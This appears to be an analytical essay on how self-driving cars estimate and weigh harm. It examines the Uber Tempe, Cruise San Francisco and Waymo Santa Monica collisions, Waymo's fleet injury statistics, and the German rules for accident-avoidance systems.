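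Waymo's 2025 description of its system has no equivalent of the Munich harm formula. Injury severity could still affect the onboard layer that checks each path, how the Critic identifies poor driving in testing, or the decision to release a new version. Injury severity is easiest to include in the release decision, because engineers could run detailed injury models on thousands of simulated crashes.

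The 2025 paper *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts harm directly into training. It multiplies the probability of a collision by its estimated harm and uses the result as a penalty while the system learns to drive. The car can then learn to avoid severe collisions more strongly than mild ones. But it also learns any errors in the harm formula, and an engineer has to retrain the system to correct them, instead of just changing a coefficient as in the Munich planner.

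Geisslinger suggests that a regulator could check a planner's ethics by making companies disclose how it works or by testing it in chosen scenarios. He considers disclosure unsuitable for neural networks, because people cannot interpret them. Testing is also difficult. In his simulations, the selfish and ethical planners drove so similarly that the difference was hardly noticeable in any one scenario and emerged only when he added up the results of all 2,000. A regulator who watched a learned planner pass a cyclist a few times would have little chance of finding out whether it was selfish.

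## Two crashes in which the car did not know what it had met

The Munich planner uses one harm curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, so it can't estimate harm until it has identified what is ahead. The three ranked collision rules need the same information because they put pedestrians and cyclists first. Investigators have described in detail two crashes in which a self-driving car never had this kind of information or lost it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

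### Tempe: a label that kept changing

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental software was approaching at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this timeline from the car's records.

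| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
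| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The radar first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, so the sensors worked well enough. The problem was how the software used the labels it gave objects. It predicted an object's path from the object's previously recorded positions and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

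Whenever the label changed, the software also stopped using the earlier positions, as if a new object had appeared. It then usually predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. If the label lasted for another reading, the software predicted that she would travel up the next lane in the same direction as the car, rather than cross the road.

Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross from their measured speed if the label stayed the same. Uber could have foreseen the problem, since its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators told the NTSB that they met people crossing between junctions.

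### The second without braking

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but the car did not brake then. Uber's engineers had limited the software to braking at no more than 7 m/s² and to increasing its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software waited one second before braking. The delay gave it time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the software did not warn her that the delay had begun.

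After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The slow build-up of braking was also an obstacle. At 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their limit, longer than the time left. The table gives rough estimates of what braking could have done from 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. The estimates ignore any lag in the brakes and the slowing already under way.

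| Braking | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
| --- | --- |
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| Everything the tyres could give (9 m/s²), at once | Stops just short |

Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³ after the crash. Removing the one-second delay without also changing that limit would have made little difference.

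The engineers had introduced the delay because they were worried about false alarms, which would make the car brake violently for nothing. A car that does this can be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. (Those figures do not show how many followed sudden braking.)

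Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

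### The operator and the company

Because its own emergency braking was restricted and Volvo's was switched off, Uber was relying on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time, and gave her distraction as the probable cause.

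The National Transportation Safety Board also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division. Research had long found that people are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and get worse as the machine improves. The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

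### What an estimate of harm would have changed

For the first four seconds after the radar detected Herzberg, the software predicted no collision. The risk would have been close to zero whatever harm the software assumed, so even a perfect injury model would not have helped.

An estimate of harm could have helped in the last 1.2 seconds. The software had by then classified Herzberg as a bicycle, which was wrong but close enough, since a cyclist is about as vulnerable as a pedestrian. Uber's design treated a collision as something the car either avoided or did not, so it attached no value to hitting her at 23 mph instead of 39, even though the slower impact would have carried about a third of the energy. A planner that minimised expected injury would have braked. But so would a planner with a simple rule to brake as hard as possible before any unavoidable collision, and Uber adopted such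 a rule after the crash.

A rule against hitting any sizeable object would also have been enough, as long as the software could predict the object's path without a label. The distances in the investigators' report imply that Herzberg walked about 30 feet (9 metres) across the road in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 m/s. A straight line through her earlier positions would have put her in the car's lane just as the car arrived. The car was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and braking at less than 3 m/s², well under half of Uber's limit, would have stopped it in time.

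Uber's engineers made roughly this change. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes and allows for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In the company's own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 identified Herzberg at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

People often walk towards a road and stop at the kerb, and a car that predicts paths without labels, by extending every movement in a straight line, will brake for many of them. Cruise recalled its software in 2024 because of unexpected braking, which its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes as a risk to anyone following closely. Labels help a car avoid these false alarms, so it makes sense to use them to refine a prediction based on movement, but Uber's software let them override that prediction.

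### San Francisco: a crash in the next lane

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan and a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and carried her on its bonnet and roof before she fell into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

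Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their timelines and drew safety lessons from them.

| Seconds from contact with the robotaxi | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −7.9 | Woman steps into the crosswalk |
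| −4.8 | Robotaxi's forecasts for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the robotaxi |
| −0.3 | Robotaxi's software labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | Software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
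| 1.83 | It starts to move again |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The software had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute. It predicted that the robotaxi would not hit her, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. Koopman argues that accelerating may have broken California law, which requires drivers to slow down or take other care when someone is in a crosswalk. NHTSA also looked into two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

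The software compared the paths of the woman and the Nissan with the robotaxi's own, but it did not check whether the woman and the Nissan would collide. Forecasting that crash would have helped the robotaxi avoid its own collision in San Francisco, although Gerdes and Thornton did not want a car to have to forecast crashes between other people.

According to Exponent, the robotaxi was doing 17.6 mph when the Nissan hit her and was about 23 metres from where it later hit her itself. A car at that speed can stop in less than 10 metres. Exponent also calculated that braking at the moment she landed would have avoided contact. These figures are hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Its other conclusion, that a human driver would probably have hit her too, is more convincing, since people typically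 take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

The robotaxi did roughly estimate harm after a collision. Its software ranked collisions by how likely they were to injure someone, on a scale related to the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, and chose a response to match. The ranking depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side. Any object the software couldn't identify counted as a vulnerable road user, so losing the correct label did not affect the response.

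The software got the woman's position wrong. It located the impact using tracking data from just before the collision, when she was lying so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar sensors. They could detect only a raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, which was to pull over into the outermost lane.

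The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so it set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were visible to a left-side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. The car stopped only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The woman survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

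The engineers could have prevented this with a more cautious default. The software already treated an unidentified object as a person, but when an object's position was uncertain, it did not default to the most dangerous one, which was under the car. A more detailed injury model would not have helped, because it would have started from the same wrong position.

People also underestimated the harm at first. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. One of them later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. But Cruise's incident team, relying on the remote staff's account, classed the crash as minor and took two hours to raise it to the most serious level.

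### Rules about collisions, before and after contact

The Tempe crash is a problem for any rule that ranks categories of object. Herzberg was in the category that the three collision rules protect most, but the software put her in three different categories in under five seconds, none of them "pedestrian". A car following those rules would have changed her priority each time the software reclassified her from "bicycle" to "other". The ranking would also have had no effect until the software predicted a collision.

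The rules would not have been enough in San Francisco, because they forbid a car from hitting a pedestrian but don't cover what it should do once it has hit one. A planner checks whether the car's path overlaps with an object ahead, and here the software had lost track of the person underneath. An engineer could extend the first rule to forbid moving while someone is touching the car, but the car would then have to detect contact underneath, where its sensors are weakest.

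Both programs also discarded information they should have kept. Uber's software dropped Herzberg's earlier positions whenever her label changed. Cruise's software lost track of a woman it had followed for 38 seconds and did not infer that she was still nearby. The laboratory robot that dithered between two others had a similar weakness, since it kept no record of which rescue it had begun, and keeping such a record requires no concept of harm.

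Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles and updated it. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise wrote that the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path, and that a car with the update would have stayed still in the October crash. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be between 2 and 20 such collisions over the 200 million driverless miles that Waymo has now covered.

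### Staying still after any contact

A rule that the car must stay still after touching anything would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. The car would need to detect only that it had touched something, not what it hit or where. But staying still is sometimes more dangerous than moving.

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over because a stopped car can cause a second crash. Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, this means only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. NHTSA, in its summary of the recall, warns that moving after a crash can also cause another crash. Which danger is greater depends on the road. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is under the car, and that driving off would seriously injure that person half the time. Moving then carries a 5% risk of serious injury.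 On a quiet street, the risk of a second serious crash during a 30-second wait is far below 5%. In the fast lane of a motorway in fog, it could be higher. (These percentages are invented.)

A person trapped under the car may also need it to move. When the robotaxi stopped, one of its tyres was resting on the woman's leg. Staying still kept the weight on her, and emergency crews took about eight minutes to arrive. Even so, they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car in place until they could free her. The car could not determine which direction would relieve the pressure and which would crush her further, so this case supports staying still unless someone at the scene can guide the car.

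Attacks are a stronger objection. The men who hit or grabbed Waymo's cars in 2026 were touching them, so a strict rule would have kept the passengers there for as long as the attackers liked. In two of Uber's 37 incidents, a passing pedestrian also vandalised a stopped test car. In most of the others, another vehicle hit the test car. After a bump from behind, with nobody on foot nearby, staying in the lane protects no one and may block an ambulance.

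A narrower rule would handle most of these cases. After hitting anything that might be a person, the car would stay still until someone had checked around and underneath it, regardless of where on the car the software located the impact. After a bump from another vehicle, it could pull over if it had tracked no pedestrians or cyclists nearby. This rule would have worked in San Francisco with the information the robotaxi had, because its software already treated unidentified objects as people.

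Koopman similarly thinks that a brief wait for remote staff is justified after a collision, and that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be underneath. The delay in San Francisco would have been short, since the staff connected within five seconds. Koopman doubts whether remote staff can help during an attack, but checking whether someone is under a car is easier than judging whether a man outside is dangerous. A passenger could judge the danger, and a car that had only been punched or grabbed could then leave by any clear path.

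The check still depends on what the staff can see. A side camera happened to show the woman's legs, but someone lying fully under the car might not appear on any screen. Cameras or contact sensors on the underside would help more here than a better model of injury.

### Changes in perception and in the rules

Newer prediction software can handle uncertain labels better. A system with a predictor like the one Shah and colleagues described in 2026 could plan for the possibility that someone pushing a bicycle is either a cyclist or a pedestrian. It would still need to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

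Uber gave up a second layer of protection when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, and restored it before resuming testing. The onboard path check in Waymo's 2025 system has a similar purpose. End-to-end networks may have no list of labels. That could remove the fault in the Herzberg crash, but it would make it much harder for investigators to reconstruct a crash as they did in Tempe.

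The rules on stopped cars have been moving away from Koopman's advice. NHTSA's 2026 letter about blocked emergency crews and California's planned fines address a much more common problem, but they also give companies a reason to get a stopped car moving quickly. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis influenced Cruise's design in the same way. Regulators could reduce that pressure by exempting cars that stay stopped because someone may be underneath or because the emergency crew has requested it.

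## The Santa Monica collision: harm judged after the event

In Tempe and San Francisco, the software misjudged or lost track of the person in front of the car. In Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child, causing minor injuries, although Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she came into view. People dispute how much worse the collision would have been with a human driver, and whether a careful driver would have avoided it.

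NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes the collision. At about 8:30 a.m. the car dropped off a passenger at an elementary school, turned left and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The car stopped almost at once, and a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

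Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* adds that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. A fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's model. At 6 mph, a car has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

Even the injury is in some doubt. Waymo and the NTSB report minor injuries, but the Santa Monica police, quoted in Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California* (2026), called the crash a "non-injury collision".

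The NTSB published its report on 3 March without determining the cause. NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 cars. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that the collision was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child. In November NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into 2,895 of the company's vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

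### The attentive-driver model

The 14 mph figure appears to come from Waymo's NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") model, which represents a sober driver who is looking at the hazard when it develops. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses the model.

The model first needs a response time. Waymo's researchers took this from recordings of real drivers whose eyes were on the road, and fitted a straight line:

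response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first sign of the surprising event to the point where the danger is plain. People respond faster when it is short. With an invented intercept of 0.4 seconds and a slope of 0.9, people would take 0.76 seconds to respond to a hazard that develops in 0.4 seconds.

A simulation then calculates the best result the driver could achieve from that moment by braking only, swerving left or swerving right. If there is still a collision, the impact speed goes into an injury model.

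This standard is demanding. Kusano and colleagues concede that no such driver exists, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road, and a real person has to choose which way to swerve without knowing what will work. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which about a tenth of the participants in one scenario crashed without any noticeable reaction, possibly because they were distracted. When Waymo's researchers substituted the model driver for the person who had to react to someone else's mistake in reconstructions of fatal crashes, the risk of serious injury fell by 84%.

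Waymo built the model to test software before release. Engineers record conflicts on a test track, using mannequins where a human pedestrian would be in danger, and then change the other road users' positions or speeds in simulation to make a collision harder to avoid. They also add scenarios from public roads and some that are wholly synthetic. The new software must match or beat the model driver on both the number of collisions and the number of serious injuries. It must do so for each type of conflict, and separately for vehicles and vulnerable road users, so good results with cars can't make up for bad ones with cyclists.

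### How much depends on a quarter of a second

Waymo has published the method, but little more than the result for the Santa Monica collision. Its statement gives no response time, braking rate or margin of error for the modelled human driver. Waymo describes the model as peer-reviewed, but peer review of the model doesn't show whether the company applied it correctly to this collision.

Waymo's claim implies that its car began to brake roughly a quarter of a second before an attentive person would have. If both brake at 8 m/s², the car needs 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human driver needs 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The car would therefore have to start braking 2 metres earlier, a distance it covers in about a quarter of a second at 17 mph.

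That is easy to believe, since a person needs time to move a foot to the brake pedal and software doesn't. The exact figure is much less certain. If the person responded a tenth of a second sooner than the model assumes, the impact would be at about 12 mph, and a tenth of a second later, at about 16 mph.

NHTSA has asked Waymo for the evidence that would help to settle this, including video of the 30 seconds before contact, the car's planned paths and its predictions of where other people would go. It has also asked how often each car has driven through a school zone and how the software recognises children and groups of children. Waymo's reply reproduces the questions, but the answers are blank in the public copy, apparently because of redaction.

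### Injury curves for pedestrians

Researchers fit injury curves for pedestrians as they do for people inside cars, except that the main input is the car's speed at impact.

Early curves overstated the danger of pedestrian collisions because police, hospitals and researchers are more likely to record serious injuries than slight ones. Suppose cars hit 1,000 people at 15 mph and seriously injure 20 of them, a risk of 2%. If the records include 18 of those 20 but only a fifth of the other 980, the risk appears to be 18 in 214, or 8.4%. Researchers can correct for this by counting each slight case five times, provided they know how many are missing. That is hard to know, though Waymo cites a NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

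Tefft (2013), in *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, weighted American records from the 1990s in this way. He found that the risk of an injury rated 4 or worse on the Abbreviated Injury Scale reached 10% at about 17 mph, 25% at 25 mph and 50% at 33 mph. Extending his curve to lower speeds gives roughly 7% at 14 mph and 2% at 6 mph. The risk of a MAIS3+ injury would be higher.

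The estimate for 6 mph is especially weak because it comes mostly from the shape of the curve, and the real risk could be far lower. The cars in the records are also about 30 years old. But even allowing for large errors, the most likely result at 14 mph was also an injury that was not severe. The girl's minor injuries are therefore poor evidence that the faster braking changed the outcome for her, although the braking almost certainly reduced the risk.

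Averages across all ages may not fit a nine-year-old either. Waymo's curves, as Kusano and colleagues describe them, do not account for a pedestrian's age. The company compensates in its tests by setting a lower threshold for children, because the lower part of the car is more likely to strike them. A collision with an adult pedestrian counts as a "serious injury event" if the estimated chance of an MAIS3+ injury is at least 10%, while the threshold for a child is 1.5%. The designers chose these thresholds, so the gap between them does not mean that children are nearly seven times as likely to be seriously hurt.

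A threshold can also hide the improvement that Waymo is claiming. On the rough estimates above, a collision with a child would count as one serious injury event at either 6 mph or 14 mph. Adding up the probabilities instead would reflect the lower risk at 6 mph. Waymo uses different curves, so its own count might distinguish between the two speeds.

### Before the child appeared

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" for its surroundings before the collision, including whether it kept to the speed limit. The notice that opened the investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes an elementary school within two blocks, children arriving, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles.

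We can't tell that from Waymo's comparison, because it puts the human driver in the "same situation", which presumably means approaching at 17 mph. *Collision Avoidance Testing* has the same limit, since it covers conflicts that someone else starts and that call for urgent action, and scores what happens from then on.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) times a driver's response from the first surprising evidence that a response is needed. But it notes that drivers often act in anticipation, and that the idea of a response time then "makes little sense". For example, a driver who expects children to run out from a line of cars outside a school at half past eight may already have slowed down.

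The table shows how much this matters, assuming that the girl came into view 7 metres ahead, that the car's brakes took hold after 0.5 seconds and the attentive driver's after 0.76, and that both braked at 8 m/s². These values are invented to reproduce Waymo's two impact speeds in the first row.

| Approach speed | Waymo's car | Attentive human driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
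| 15 mph | Stops 0.8 metres short | Hits her at 9 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 2.5 metres short | Stops 1.1 metres short |

The car prevented most of the harm compared with an attentive person driving at 17 mph, but it caused a collision that the same person driving at 12 mph would not have had. These baselines differ by only 5 mph. Philosophers who define harm by what would otherwise have happened face the same choice of baseline.

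The table uses the same distance to the girl for every speed, but a slower car would also have reached her later. She was crossing from the car's left and its front-right corner hit her, so she had nearly got past. A slight delay might have let her clear the car, even without faster braking.

It is unclear whether the car broke the speed limit by reaching 17 mph. The limit was 25 mph where it hit her, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the collision. That is possible, but the car had just turned from a stop sign and may have reached 17 mph only after leaving the zone. Accelerating gently, at 1 m/s², it would have needed about 6 metres to go from 15 to 17 mph. If it braked for the last 3 metres or so, it had about 9 metres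 in which to accelerate. Its recorded speed at the end of the zone would show whether it was speeding there.

A car can keep to the speed limit and still not be cautious enough. While the sign applies, the limit is the same at 8:30 a.m. as on an empty street at 9:30, but a hidden child is more likely to step into the road at 8:30. NHTSA's question is better for judging how the car should drive near schools, though Waymo's is a fair way to judge the last second before the collision.

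### Injury rates for the whole fleet

Counting injuries over many miles does not require choosing a starting point. A car that slows down near a school and never has to brake hard gets full credit, because the injury it avoided is not in the count.

Waymo publishes such counts for five metropolitan areas, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares them with police records of human drivers in the same counties, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The rates are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

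| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the roughly 93 expected of human drivers. The reduction was 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. It was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%, and these account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, about half the total.

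The figure for serious injuries rests on very few events, about 3 against an expected 58. The usual 95% range for the true average, given a count of 3, is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is plausibly between about 85% and 99%, which is still very large.

In a post on 24 September, Waymo estimated that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming one injured person per crash avoided. The number is the difference between two rates, multiplied by the miles driven, so nobody could say who these people are.

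The human benchmark for injuries is adjusted upward to include the 32% of crashes that police don't know about, which makes Waymo look slightly better. Without this correction, the benchmark falls to about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction to 74%. The Santa Monica collision illustrates a bias against Waymo. Waymo counts any alleged injury, so this presumably counts as an injury crash, but police might have recorded an identical collision by a human driver as involving no injury.

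The choice of benchmark matters more. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a careful person. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. It also can't adjust for time of day with the mileage data it has, even though people crash more often late at night.

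*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Outsiders can check much of it, because companies must report these crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the report numbers and the miles behind its rates. But the comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, including any it may have provoked, and harm that involves no crash, such as a delay to an ambulance. An average over 271 million miles is also very weak evidence of how the cars behave in the few hundred metres around a school at drop-off time. They could be less cautious there than good human drivers without visibly changing the average.

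### Using harm in design and testing

The car does not have to run any of these calculations. Waymo's engineers estimate the probability of serious injury in simulated collisions, where they know the exact impact speed, and the car on the road uses software that has passed these simulated tests.

Harm has also influenced how strict the test is. Kusano and colleagues compare the software with a faster-reacting human when the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist rather than a vehicle, partly because those collisions are more likely to be severe. This judgement about injury is made once for a whole category, like the ranking in Gerdes and Thornton's collision rules. But it can be revised as injury data improve, and it doesn't force the car to choose a head-on crash over a slow bump.

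The test does not estimate the risk that hard braking will cause another driver to hit the car from behind, because that would require predicting that driver's behavior. Rear-end crashes account for the largest group of Waymo's injuries, so this risk deserves its own test.

Engineers could decide how cautious a car should be near schools in a similar way. They could simulate thousands of cases in which a child runs out from a line of stopped cars, at different distances and speeds, and use injury curves to compare approach speeds. The result might be a rule to drive at no more than 12 mph past a line of stopped cars near a school when children are arriving or leaving. To follow it, the car would need a map, a clock and a way to detect when vehicles are blocking its view. Over 200 metres, the slower speed would add about 11 seconds to the trip.

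## German law: what a car may take into account

In Waymo's software tests, a simulated collision with a child counts as serious at a much lower estimated risk of injury than one with an adult. German law might prohibit a car from making a similar distinction when choosing between two people in danger.

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry managers and a Catholic bishop to write ethical rules for self-driving cars. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. The government drew on them for a law on autonomous driving, which took effect in July 2021. Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023) describes the law as the first attempt anywhere to regulate such cars comprehensively.

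### The commission's rules

As Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) note in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, the German code begins with the aim of reducing harm. Under the code, regulators should license self-driving cars only if the cars do less harm than human drivers. Regulators can check that by counting injuries across a fleet, so cars don't have to estimate anything to meet this requirement.

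For emergencies in which some damage is unavoidable, the Ethics Commission added more specific rules:

- A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- It must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may "offset" victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
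- People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

The commission wrote that no technology could yet reliably forecast the impact of an accident, and that a choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to program it in advance.

The commission also gave counterexamples to its rule about property. Hitting a road tanker could cause an oil spill, and damage to the power grid could black out a city. To minimise injuries, a car would have to predict such consequences. The commission kept the simple rule because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases. Gerdes and Thornton defended their ranked collision rules in much the same way.

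### What the law adopted

The wording of the law comes from the government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

1. It avoids and reduces damage.
2. If the car must damage one legally protected interest or another, the system considers how important each is, and gives human life the highest priority.
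3. If the car must endanger one human life or another, the system gives no further weight to anyone because of personal characteristics.

The official reasons for the bill give the commission's list (age, sex, and physical or mental constitution) as examples of such characteristics. Kirchmair points out that the law leaves out the rest of the commission's rule. The law doesn't forbid offsetting victims or require a car to save the larger number, so manufacturers can choose whether to program cars to do so.

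The transport ministry's ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), requires a car to detect people, animals and objects, predict how they will move, weigh the risks to everything the law protects, and choose a suitable manoeuvre. The car must assume that other moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s². Mobileye's researchers wanted regulators to set such values.

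The ordinance also limits acceleration to 2.4 m/s² in normal operation when a vehicle carries standing or unbelted passengers. A stricter or looser limit would change how many of them fall. Choosing the limit therefore involves a judgement about injury, but the vehicle only has to detect whether anyone is standing or unbelted.

Under another provision, a car that can protect its passengers' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside must not rank those people below its passengers. According to Kirchmair, this became known as the "Mercedes rule" after a Mercedes representative said the company's cars would put their occupants first. The selfish planner in the Munich simulations would break this rule.

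### What each rule requires a car to know

The table includes one item from the commission's commentary, which says that programming could justifiably prefer an injury to a death.

| Rule | Information needed | Survival probability needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spare people before property | Which objects are people or contain people | No |
| Ignore personal characteristics | None | No |
| Injure as few people as possible | How many people each path would hit | No |
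| Do not put occupants first | Whether a path endangers lives inside or outside the car | No, only a threshold for danger to life |
| Prefer an injury to a death | Which collision is more likely to kill | A rough one |

Even telling people from property can be difficult. An oncoming robotaxi may be empty, as Waymo's was in Santa Monica. If a self-driving car hit an empty robotaxi to avoid a pedestrian, it would damage only property outside the car itself. But if the car's software cannot detect whether anyone is inside the robotaxi, it has to treat it as occupied.

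The preference for injury over death may also be part of the law. The German government mentions both the right to life and the right to physical integrity in its reasons, and if these count as different interests, a car must avoid a death even if someone else's leg is broken as a result. The Munich planner could not reliably do that, because its harm score does not distinguish a broken hip from a death. But impact speed would usually be enough to tell which of two collisions was more likely to kill, so a car would not need survival estimates like the 45% and 11% in *I, Robot*.

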